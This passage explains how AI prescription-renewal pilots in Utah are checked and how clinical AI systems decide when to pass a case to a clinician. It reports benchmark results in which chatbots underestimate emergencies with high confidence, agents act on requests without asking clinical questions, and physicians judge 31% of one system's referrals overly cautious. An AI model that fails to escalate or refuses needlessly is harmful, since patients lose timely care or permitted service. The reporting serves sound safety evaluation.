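| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients, with two physicians checking each |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

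According to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot like Nolla's must reach the required number of cases, show at least 95% agreement with physicians and have no missed hard stops before the first stage ends. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under prior review. Doctronic's rule originally required 250 cases in total, but the state later changed it to 250 for each group of medicines. The change is sensible because good results with cholesterol drugs are weak evidence of how the system will perform with blood thinners.

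Reviewing a prescription before it goes out can protect the patient who asked for it. Later review can limit the harm to that patient, but it mostly protects future patients. Once physicians read only one prescription in ten, they won't see most one-off mistakes, though they should still notice a repeated one. Finding no serious mistake in the first 100 patients would be weak evidence about rare errors, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

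In May 2026, results came out for Doctronic's first five months, when physicians still checked every renewal in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them thought renewal was appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious.

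The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. In an earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials said nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months of use, and that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The available figure for Nolla comes from the company's internal tests, which showed over 96% agreement with doctors, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

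Agreement rates can hide errors caused by missing information, and a bigger sample would not fix this. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If the system had not recorded that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician reading its summary might also miss it and agree with the system.

### What the system never receives

Suppose software is monitoring Mrs Cole overnight. At two in the morning a nurse gives her paracetamol for a fever, but has to respond to another patient's alarm before recording the dose. When Mrs Cole's temperature falls, the software has no record of the drug, so it treats the fall as a sign that the infection is settling.

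An hour later a doctor examines Mrs Cole, finds that her legs are swollen, and begins to suspect fluid on the lungs. This has no effect on the software's estimate until the doctor types it in, and even then it has none if the doctor types it as free text and the software reads only numbers. If Mrs Cole had told the day doctor that she did not want to go to intensive care, software that applies the hospital's standard plan would still send for the intensive care team.

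A colleague taking over could have learned all of this by talking to the nurse and Mrs Cole, and by looking at her legs. Software gets only what a person or device has entered in a form it can use. It may also be unable to interpret missing information, such as whether an empty allergy field means that Mrs Cole has no allergies or that nobody asked.

Doctronic's pilot has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record with a full medical record. The dispensing record shows what pharmacies supplied, but it does not reliably show kidney function, blood pressure or a bad reaction to a single dose. It may also omit a recent pregnancy, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant. Doctronic's questions can recover some of this from the patient, but patients can't report a change in their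 blood tests if they don't know about it.

Critics wanted the state to require access to a full record. The office recommended a milder rule, under which Doctronic encourages patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and notes the reason if they decline. It pointed out that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most. Human prescribers often work from partial records too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve renewals from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of many medicines from the pharmacy's own file.

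The memorandum acknowledged the limits of that comparison. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them, whereas Doctronic handles the cases in which the history of a long-term illness matters most. The office was somewhat reassured by the list of medicines, which was supposed to leave out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also asked for blood test results on file for patients taking certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the list had not solved the problem. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

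### False information in the record

A fuller record helps only if it is accurate. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers gave 20 large language models medical misinformation from different kinds of sources. Errors in realistic-looking discharge notes misled the models more easily than errors in social media conversations. The error rate with false doctors' notes was 47%, according to the headline of HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). The researchers had planted the errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often models go wrong with ordinary notes.

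A hospital's AI system works mainly from documents that look authoritative, such as discharge notes. Giving a discharge note more weight than a social media post is usually reasonable, but a wrong dose in the note looks the same as a correct one. A clinician may also believe the wrong dose, but can ask the patient what they actually take.

A clinician who delegates a task therefore can't assume that the system will spot a mistake in the record. One protection is to compare two independent sources, as Doctronic's system does when it checks the photographed label against the dispensing record. Comparison works less well when one error has spread to several documents, for instance because a hospital doctor copied the wrong dose from a referral letter. The documents then agree, so the system has no conflict to detect.

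### When the AI system resumes

After stepping in, a clinician often hands the work back to the AI system. This is a second delegation, though it is easy to treat it as just pressing a button.

Suppose a pump in intensive care adjusts a patient's insulin automatically. A doctor halves the rate because the nurses are about to stop the patient's liquid feed for a scan, then returns the pump to automatic control. If the pump receives only the new rate, it still calculates doses as if the feed were running. It raises the insulin again at the next slightly high glucose reading, and the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low during the scan.

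The information the pump needs depends on why the doctor intervened. If the feed is stopping, the pump needs that new fact about the patient and the time when it will stop applying. If the doctor thinks the glucose target is too strict for this patient, the pump needs a new target. If the glucose sensor had slipped, the pump needs an instruction to discard the last hour's readings. The software could record all three interventions identically, as a doctor turning the rate down.

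The doctor also has to enter anything that happened under manual control, such as a glucose dose given by syringe, and decide whether to restore all of the pump's former authority. The pump could then display the updated information and its next planned step so the doctor can correct any errors before leaving the bedside.

In Utah, a doctor who has no contact with Doctronic could make a decision that leaves the system's information about a patient out of date. For example, a doctor might stop a patient's blood pressure tablets because she has been fainting. The office's memorandum noted that a prescription can stay active in dispensing data after a doctor has discontinued it. Lowering the dose would have created a new prescription, which would have sent the next renewal request to a physician, but stopping the drug creates none. When the patient asks for her usual tablets a month later, the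 system may find a valid label and a matching record. The renewal then depends on whether she mentions the fainting or the doctor's decision when the system asks about recent changes.

Unexplained overrides can also affect how a system handles later patients' requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That makes sense if the system misjudged the information it had. But a physician may have approved a renewal because the patient explained something on a video call. If the company counts that case as excessive caution, it may tune the system to approve similar requests without the explanation. Recording a short reason with each override would let the company distinguish misjudgments from cases where the physician had new information.

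### The argument over wider delegation

The strongest reason for delegating more is that many patients wait a long time for a clinician or never see one. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and 11 counties have none, according to 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. The Utah office expects waits for renewals to shrink from weeks or months to minutes. It cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects.

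Software may also be more consistent. Doctronic's system asks its questions and checks for drug interactions at every renewal, which a doctor with a long queue may not do. AMIE's more thorough histories also suggest this, at least with actors playing patients.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in a letter that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system handles only existing prescriptions and that patients must still see a physician regularly.

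The board compared the system with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, while the state compared it with a doctor working through a queue. If doctors only glance at most renewals, the AI system's questions could be an improvement. The office admitted that little national data exists on how carefully doctors review renewals, so neither side could show that its comparison was the realistic one.

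Most prescribers seem to be closer to the board's view. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026). Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval, even for patients with no complicated conditions. Support for new prescriptions was 5% or less, whether the drug was low-risk or high-risk. By that measure, Nolla's acne creams are more objectionable than Doctronic's renewals, although a wrongly renewed blood thinner could do far more harm than the wrong cream. The researchers recruited through institutional mailing lists, so the figures may not represent prescribers in general.

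Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of AI systems that carry out multi-step medical tasks, and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert panels. MASAI's researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A comparable study of prescribing would follow patients who renew prescriptions through an AI system and similar patients who renew through a clinic, and count the bleeds, falls and hospital admissions in each group. Utah has scheduled most of its outcome measures for the later stages of Doctronic's pilot, when physicians will check fewer prescriptions in advance.

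## When should an AI system pass a case to a clinician?

Doctronic's system passes a prescription renewal to a physician when the patient's answers conflict or point to a complication. Any AI system that does part of its work alone needs rules like these. Its designers have to decide which signs justify interrupting a clinician and how strong those signs must be.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to pass a case to a clinician when the system's confidence is low, but this misses mistakes made with high confidence. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave chatbots invented messages from or about people with psychiatric problems and asked how urgently each person needed help. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency,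 so the rule would have caught none of those 23 errors.

Researchers can also measure confidence without asking the model for a number. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a small language model that took histories, ordered tests and diagnosed common acute illnesses in 551 simulated consultations. They used each method to pick the half of the cases that were safest to leave unreviewed.

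The probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis were a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was right. Of the diagnoses selected by these probabilities, 89.8% were right, compared with 84% across all cases. Running each consultation five times and preferring diagnoses on which the runs agreed raised the figure to 98.9%. Asking the model to rate whether the collected findings were sufficient for a diagnosis, without showing it the diagnosis it had proposed, worked equally well and took less computation.

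These two methods miss different errors. In a separate set of patients with abdominal pain, the model diagnosed one who had gallstones with biliary colic in the first run and, correctly, with an inflamed gallbladder in the other four. The sufficiency rating was high because the findings were complete, so only the repeated runs revealed a problem. But repetition does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. When the researchers removed the scans from the records of 181 patients with liver cancer, the share of correct diagnoses in the chosen half fell from 98.9% to 84.6%, and some of the wrong diagnoses recurred across runs.

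Software may also give a confident answer about a case unlike anything in its training data, such as a child's X-ray when it was trained only on adults'. A separate check can compare new cases with the training data and escalate the unusual ones. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, place this check before an agent makes a plan. The check cannot catch mistakes in cases that look ordinary, and its value depends on what counts as ordinary. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of remote patient monitoring, compared two simple alarms with clinicians' judgement. An alarm that adapted to usual readings missed 81.7% of the cases that needed action, because it treated chronically abnormal values as normal. An alarm with fixed limits went off for about 41% of the cases that needed no action.

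Missing and conflicting facts are easier to detect if the record has fixed fields, because a program can check whether the patient's weight is blank or two doses differ. It can't detect a wrong dose that every document repeats, and it may miss a contradiction between a number and a sentence in a nurse's note. The system can resolve some problems itself, such as by asking a patient about a dose they forgot to mention, but it should alert a clinician at once if two potassium results disagree and one is dangerously high.

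Red-flag symptoms, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body, justify escalation however confident the system is. A list of these symptoms catches emergencies that present in the typical way. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that advises people how urgently to seek care. Medical Economics reports that the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly but underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases that three physicians agreed were emergencies. It advised seeing a physician within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

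The psychiatric test suggests how this can happen. Chatbots that underestimated an emergency often noted that the person was deteriorating severely, but chose a less urgent level because two familiar red flags, active suicidal intent and violence, were absent.

A limit on what an AI system may do without a clinician's approval works even if the system notices nothing wrong with the patient. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents whose instructions forbade them to give a definitive diagnosis or stop a medicine without a provider's approval. Designers can also build the limit into the software as a permission gate, which blocks the action even if the model ignores its instructions. But these limits don't protect a patient who is in danger and asks for something the system is allowed to do. For example, a patient may ask to change pharmacy while their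 record mentions suicidal thoughts and their symptoms are getting worse. The agents often processed such requests without asking any clinical questions.

### Deriving the threshold

An authority limit is either reached or not. Most other triggers only indicate that a case is more likely to need a clinician, so someone has to decide how likely that must be before the system passes the case on. The decision depends on how serious it would be to keep a case that needs a clinician, compared with passing on one that doesn't.

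Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, give each correct decision a value of 1, whether the system escalates or keeps the case. An unnecessary escalation costs 1 and a missed one costs 5. If *p* is the probability that the case needs a clinician, the two choices have these expected values:

- Escalate: *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1
- Keep the case: (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 5 = 1 − 6*p*

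The system should escalate a case when the expected value of escalating, 2*p* − 1, is greater than the expected value of keeping the case, 1 − 6*p*, where *p* is the probability that the case needs a clinician. This simplifies to 8*p* > 2, so the system should escalate when *p* is above 0.25. If the penalty for a missed escalation rises from 5 to 10, the expected value of keeping the case becomes 1 − 11*p*, the condition becomes 13*p* > 2, and the threshold falls to about 0.15. If missed and unnecessary escalations both have a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5.

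A system that follows this rule will often call a clinician for patients who don't need one. If it refers ten patients who each have a 30% chance of needing a clinician, about seven will not need one. Physicians considered 31% of Doctronic's clinical referrals overly cautious, but that does not by itself show that the threshold was bad.

How much weight to give a missed escalation relative to an unnecessary one is a judgement, and Zheng and colleagues did not derive their weights from measured harm or staffing costs. A hospital might reasonably give missed escalations more relative weight for possible sepsis than for a rash. Unnecessary escalations also do more harm if clinicians already have alert fatigue.

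The calculation also depends on an accurate probability. Suppose the system gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of needing a clinician, when 30 of them do. It keeps all 100 cases and scores 70 − 150 = −80, whereas escalating them all would have scored 30 − 70 = −40. If it instead gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance when only 10 need a clinician, it escalates them all and scores 10 − 90 = −80, whereas keeping them would have scored 90 − 50 = 40.

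A hospital can correct this kind of error by comparing the system's predicted probabilities with what happened to its own patients. This works only if patients with higher predicted probabilities are more likely to need a clinician. If the system gives nearly everyone the same number, no threshold will separate the patients who need a clinician from those who don't.

Confidence in a diagnosis also differs from *p*. A system that is 95% confident that a patient is having a heart attack should escalate the case because its confidence is high.

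### Learning when to defer

The cost rule assumes that a clinician who receives the case will get it right. Learned deferral drops that assumption and uses past cases to estimate when the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI system. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) showed that such a method can save work if it accounts for diagnostic uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, the algorithm deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same overall accuracy score.

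The best-known example is Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed it to work with an existing diagnostic AI system that a hospital can't modify. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. For breast screening, it works like this:

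1. The researchers collect past mammograms with three facts about each: the diagnostic AI's score, the radiologists' opinion, and whether the woman had cancer.
2. They estimate how often the AI and the radiologists were right at each score, separately for women with and without cancer. They smooth these estimates so that a few odd cases do not determine the result.
3. They choose how much weight to give to finding cancers and how much to avoiding false alarms.
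4. With those weights, they calculate at which scores the radiologists did better than the AI. These scores form the deferral region.
5. When a new mammogram arrives, CoDoC looks only at its score. If the score is in the deferral region, radiologists read the mammogram in the usual way, without the AI. Otherwise the AI's decision stands.

The researchers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and a third radiologist may settle disagreements. With CoDoC, the number of women called back for further tests would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with the same cancer detection rate. Readings per case would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7, which implies that no radiologist would have looked at the mammograms of roughly two-thirds of the women. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist read every mammogram.

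CoDoC was less useful for tuberculosis. The researchers combined it with five commercial products that read chest X-rays from Dhaka, and it improved three of them but not the two most accurate. They then let CoDoC learn from the test answers to see whether a better rule could have helped, but there was still almost no improvement. Deferral helps only if the score can pick out cases where clinicians do better than the software.

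In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the work between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

A rule learned from past readings may also stop working if the clinicians' performance changes, for instance because they are more tired or have less practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. CoDoC improved on the accuracy of each radiologist whose readings it had not learned from, but this does not show what happens after radiologists spend years reading only the cases that software sends them.

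CoDoC's results also depend on the assumption that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved. The radiologists in the old data had never received a case from CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself described the settings as hypothetical. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician decided how to treat hospital patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

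On these difficult decisions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the AI's prediction. Withholding the prediction restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give needed treatment more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not.

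Qiu and colleagues propose a test for hospitals to run before letting a system handle any cases alone. The hospital tries the system on 120 to 300 local cases and checks its accuracy on the half that it would handle alone. The lower end of the margin of error for that accuracy must be at least 95%. If the system fails with one run per case, the hospital tries five runs per case, and if that fails too, clinicians review everything. On varied cases from nine groups of specialties, the small model was right in only 55% of the half it would have handled alone. A much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was right in 86%, which was still too low.

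### When the facts change

CoDoC makes one decision about one image. An assistant that answers patients' messages has to notice reasons to escalate while information is still arriving. Zheng and colleagues published a test of this in October 2026, with 400 invented episodes. They wrote 40 scenarios about updating notes, finding evidence, answering patients and routing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario came in two wordings and five versions:

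- clean, with complete and consistent information
- missing, without a fact needed for the decision
- stale, with an outdated summary placed after newer information
- conflict, with sources that contradict each other or a patient who plays down worrying findings
- late, with a red flag that arrives after the request

The model had to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. It should answer a routine request for more thyroid medicine, but ask for the dose if the request leaves it out. It should escalate if the patient then mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone.

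The researchers used 80 episodes for development and 320 for testing, of which 100 required escalation. They tested five freely downloadable models, all small by current standards, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows how often each model chose an acceptable action when its instructions included a safety checklist, and how many required escalations it missed.

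| Model | Clean | Missing | Stale | Conflict | Late | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |

The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right in 97% of clean episodes but only 78% of those with a conflict. Gemma's results are odd because it tends to ask for clarification, which is the right response when information is missing but not when it is complete.

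Many models identified the danger but responded too weakly. When escalation was required, Qwen3.5-9B asked a question instead 29% of the time. In one episode, a request for potassium came with a low morning result and a newer one that was dangerously high but possibly faulty. Gemma described the danger correctly but abstained, with 95% confidence.

The safety checklist did not reliably help. It reduced Qwen3.5-9B's missed escalations from 48% to 32%, but raised Gemma's from 36% to 48% by pushing it towards asking questions. The models' stated confidence was not much use either, since it averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Escalating on low confidence alone did not improve results for any model.

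The researchers then added a rule-based controller, a small program that can override the model's choice. It searches the text for phrases that suggest a contradiction, a missing fact or a red flag, and combines them with the model's confidence to calculate a risk score. The controller escalates the case if the score is high, and replaces an answer with a question if the score is moderate. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, while the models escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need escalation.

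For Qwen3.5-9B the benefit was doubtful. Its score improved when a missed escalation counted five times as much as an unnecessary one, but its overall accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. When the researchers left out episodes with more than one acceptable action, the improvement in score disappeared.

The controller also depended heavily on exact wording. When the researchers reworded 30 phrases that it recognised, changing "shortness of breath" to "dyspnea", for instance, it recognised none of the new versions. It also raised false alarms, such as finding a numb arm in the words "pharmacy, lot number". A second program that compared meanings recognised 90% of the reworded red flags but only 30% of the reworded missing facts. The researchers did not test this program as a full replacement for the controller.

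In this study, one author decided which actions were correct, and no clinician checked those decisions. The study also used only 40 underlying scenarios. Its results are good evidence that a model can do well on tidy cases and badly on altered versions of the same cases, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many escalations a current product would miss.

### Results from stronger models

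Zheng and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models. Vatanparvar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, tested ten models, including leading commercial ones, in 1,200 simulated conversations each. The models could book appointments, request prescriptions and put patients in the queue for a video visit. All ten reliably escalated clear emergencies. On triage quality, meaning whether the model asked enough questions and recommended the right level of care, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 88% of conversations, GPT-5.5 passed 76% and the weakest models passed 32%.

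The stronger models mostly failed by acting before they had asked enough questions. The same model could question one patient carefully and process the next patient's request immediately. When the researchers added clinical screening and safety principles to an agent's instructions, it passed nearly 99% of conversations on every measure. This result is more encouraging than the checklist's effect on Gemma, and may mean that stronger models make better use of such instructions. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the conversations, including their own. Clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations, and their scores were usually within one point of the AI graders' on a five-point scale. The AI graders were stricter about safety.

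The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, underestimated 5.5% of emergencies. That is far below the 32% of escalations that Qwen3.5-9B missed, but the psychiatric task was easier because a single message contained all the relevant facts. Neither test compared the same case with and without a contradiction, so it is unclear how much of the drop in performance caused by contradictions remains in stronger models.

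### Too early or too late

Monitoring software reassesses whether to escalate after every reading. Suppose the software watching Mrs Cole puts the chance that she needs a doctor at 20% at one in the morning, 30% at two and 80% at four. With a threshold of 25%, it calls a doctor at two, when she probably doesn't need one. A call at four would be much more likely to be justified, but by then she might already need a ventilator.

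How long the software can wait depends on what has to happen after the call. If Mrs Cole could need a ventilator in three hours, the doctor takes 40 minutes to reach and examine her, and intensive care needs another hour to prepare a bed, the software can wait at most 80 minutes. It has less time on a night when one doctor is covering several wards. The cost rule leaves this out, because it gives a correct escalation the same value however late it comes.

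In many of the missed emergencies in these tests, the AI system did refer the patient to care, but too late. In all 23 of the underestimated psychiatric emergencies, the advice was to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, the small model Llama 3.1 8B told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately. It had a perfect safety score under an earlier scoring rule, which counted a miss only when a model kept a patient at the clinic for treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the emergencies but also tended to send less urgent patients to hospital immediately.

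That caution takes up clinicians' attention. In the psychiatric test, 97% of the chatbots' wrong answers were too urgent. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that Polaris 4, an AI system that handles calls with patients, escalated 0.77% of calls, down from 3.40% in an earlier version, while its rate of escalation errors also fell. These figures come from the system's developers, but they suggest that a system can interrupt clinicians less often without missing more cases.

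A hospital can also make early escalation less burdensome by having the software first ask a nurse to check the patient. If an unnecessary nurse check is a fifth as burdensome as an unnecessary doctor's visit, the threshold for Mrs Cole falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. The nurse would then see her at one o'clock, an hour before the software would have called the doctor.

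## Who receives an AI alert, and what makes someone act on it?

A prediction changes Mrs Cole's care only if five things happen. The software has to send an alert, somebody has to see it and understand what it means for her, and someone with the authority to act has to accept the next step and take it. Hospital software usually records when an alert is sent and opened. The other steps happen on the phone, at the bedside or in someone's head, and leave much less trace.

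### From laboratory result to treatment

For *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, Yao, Deng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 46 staff at two hospitals in Shaoyang, China, about what happens to laboratory requests and results. The study was not about AI, but a laboratory that finds a dangerous potassium level, much like monitoring software, has detected a problem it cannot treat and has to find somebody who can.

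One laboratory worker said, "Calling is easy; closing the loop is hard." The caller could not tell whether the person who answered could act on the result, whether the responsible doctor had understood it, or whether anyone had treated the patient. At night the laboratory often reached the nurses' station first, and the nurse then had to find a doctor who might be in the middle of a procedure or covering several wards. One participant described the result as "still waiting for an owner" even though the computer already showed it as notified.

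One of the hospitals relied more on electronic acknowledgement, and staff there described closing the record with a click without settling who would act. At the other, staff more often rang a doctor they knew, which was quick but depended on who was on duty and left patchier records. Neither method was reliably better. In one account that ended well, a laboratory worker reached the on-call doctor directly, heard the doctor read the result back, and wrote down the decision. The call worked because the doctor had the authority to decide.

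Yao and colleagues propose that a handover of this kind should identify the problem and a receiver with authority, get an acknowledgement, reach the doctor responsible, record what that doctor decided, and go to someone else if nobody takes it on. The decision can be a justified choice to do nothing. They have not tested the list and had no data on what happened to patients. Both interviewers came from the hospitals' laboratory departments, which may have made the laboratory's frustrations more prominent.

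An option to record "no action needed" is even more useful for AI alerts than for laboratory results, because most AI alerts turn out to need none.

### The arithmetic of false alerts

Suppose software monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 need action. It sends an alert for 80% of the patients who need action (its sensitivity) and no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Need action | Do not need action | Total |
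|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, or about one in seven. If a nurse takes ten minutes to check each alert, the checks take 19 hours, including more than 16 hours on false alerts.

Higher sensitivity would barely help the nurse. If the software caught all 20 patients, the share of correct alerts would rise from 14% to 17%. Raising the specificity to 95% would halve the false alerts to 49, and about one alert in four would then be correct. The share also depends on how many patients are sick. On a unit where 200 patients in 1,000 need action, the original software would send 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so a tool that does well in intensive care can send mostly false alerts on an ordinary ward.

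Patients can also miss the care they need after a correct alert. Suppose each of the four steps after sending (seeing, understanding, accepting and acting) succeeds 90% of the time. About ten or eleven of the 16 patients with true alerts would get the care they need. Raising the software's sensitivity to 90% would bring that to about 12. Raising each human step to 95% instead would bring it to 13.

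The best-known example of a heavy alert burden is the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis later in the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

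Many of the correct alerts added little. The model identified 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. A clinician would have had to look into about 38 stays with an alert to find one such patient.

Epic's own figures were much better because, as the university explains, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to predict when doctors would suspect sepsis.

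Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all four. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy the threshold another hospital uses.

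In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one. The validation did not measure whether either version saves lives.

A burden this heavy can lead to alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Skipping alerts can be sensible when they are usually wrong, but a nurse who skips the six false alerts will also skip the true one.

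### Alerts to people who can treat

Hospitals have sent sepsis and deterioration alerts to quite different people.

| System | Who gets the alert first | What that person does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | The treating clinician | Confirms or dismisses possible sepsis | Observational study of patients with alerts |
| Epic flag with pharmacist notification | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | Speed up antibiotics | Randomised trial |
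| Sepsis Watch | A nurse outside the emergency department | Reads the record and phones the doctor | Interviews with staff |
| COMPOSER | An emergency department nurse | Decides whether to tell the doctor | Before-and-after study |
| Advance Alert Monitor | A remote team of nurses | Screens alerts and contacts the hospital | Staggered introduction across hospitals |

Johns Hopkins researchers developed TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) with nurses and intensive care doctors, and Adams and colleagues published its main results in 2022. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate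 was about 3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or absent ones, rather than care with TREWS and care without it. A doctor on a quiet shift may confirm an alert sooner and give better care in other ways. Some cases of sepsis are also easier to recognise and treat. The researchers could adjust for what was in the record but not for how busy the doctor was.

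Randomised trials deal with this problem better, though most have been small. In one from the same review, an American emergency department added a sepsis flag to the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median time spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 days to 24.1. The flag came from Epic's original model, which did so badly in Michigan. A weak prediction may still be useful if it reaches somebody who can get the drug to the patient, although the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the pharmacist and how much to the flag.

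In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients with sepsis who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because most patients were already getting antibiotics quickly.

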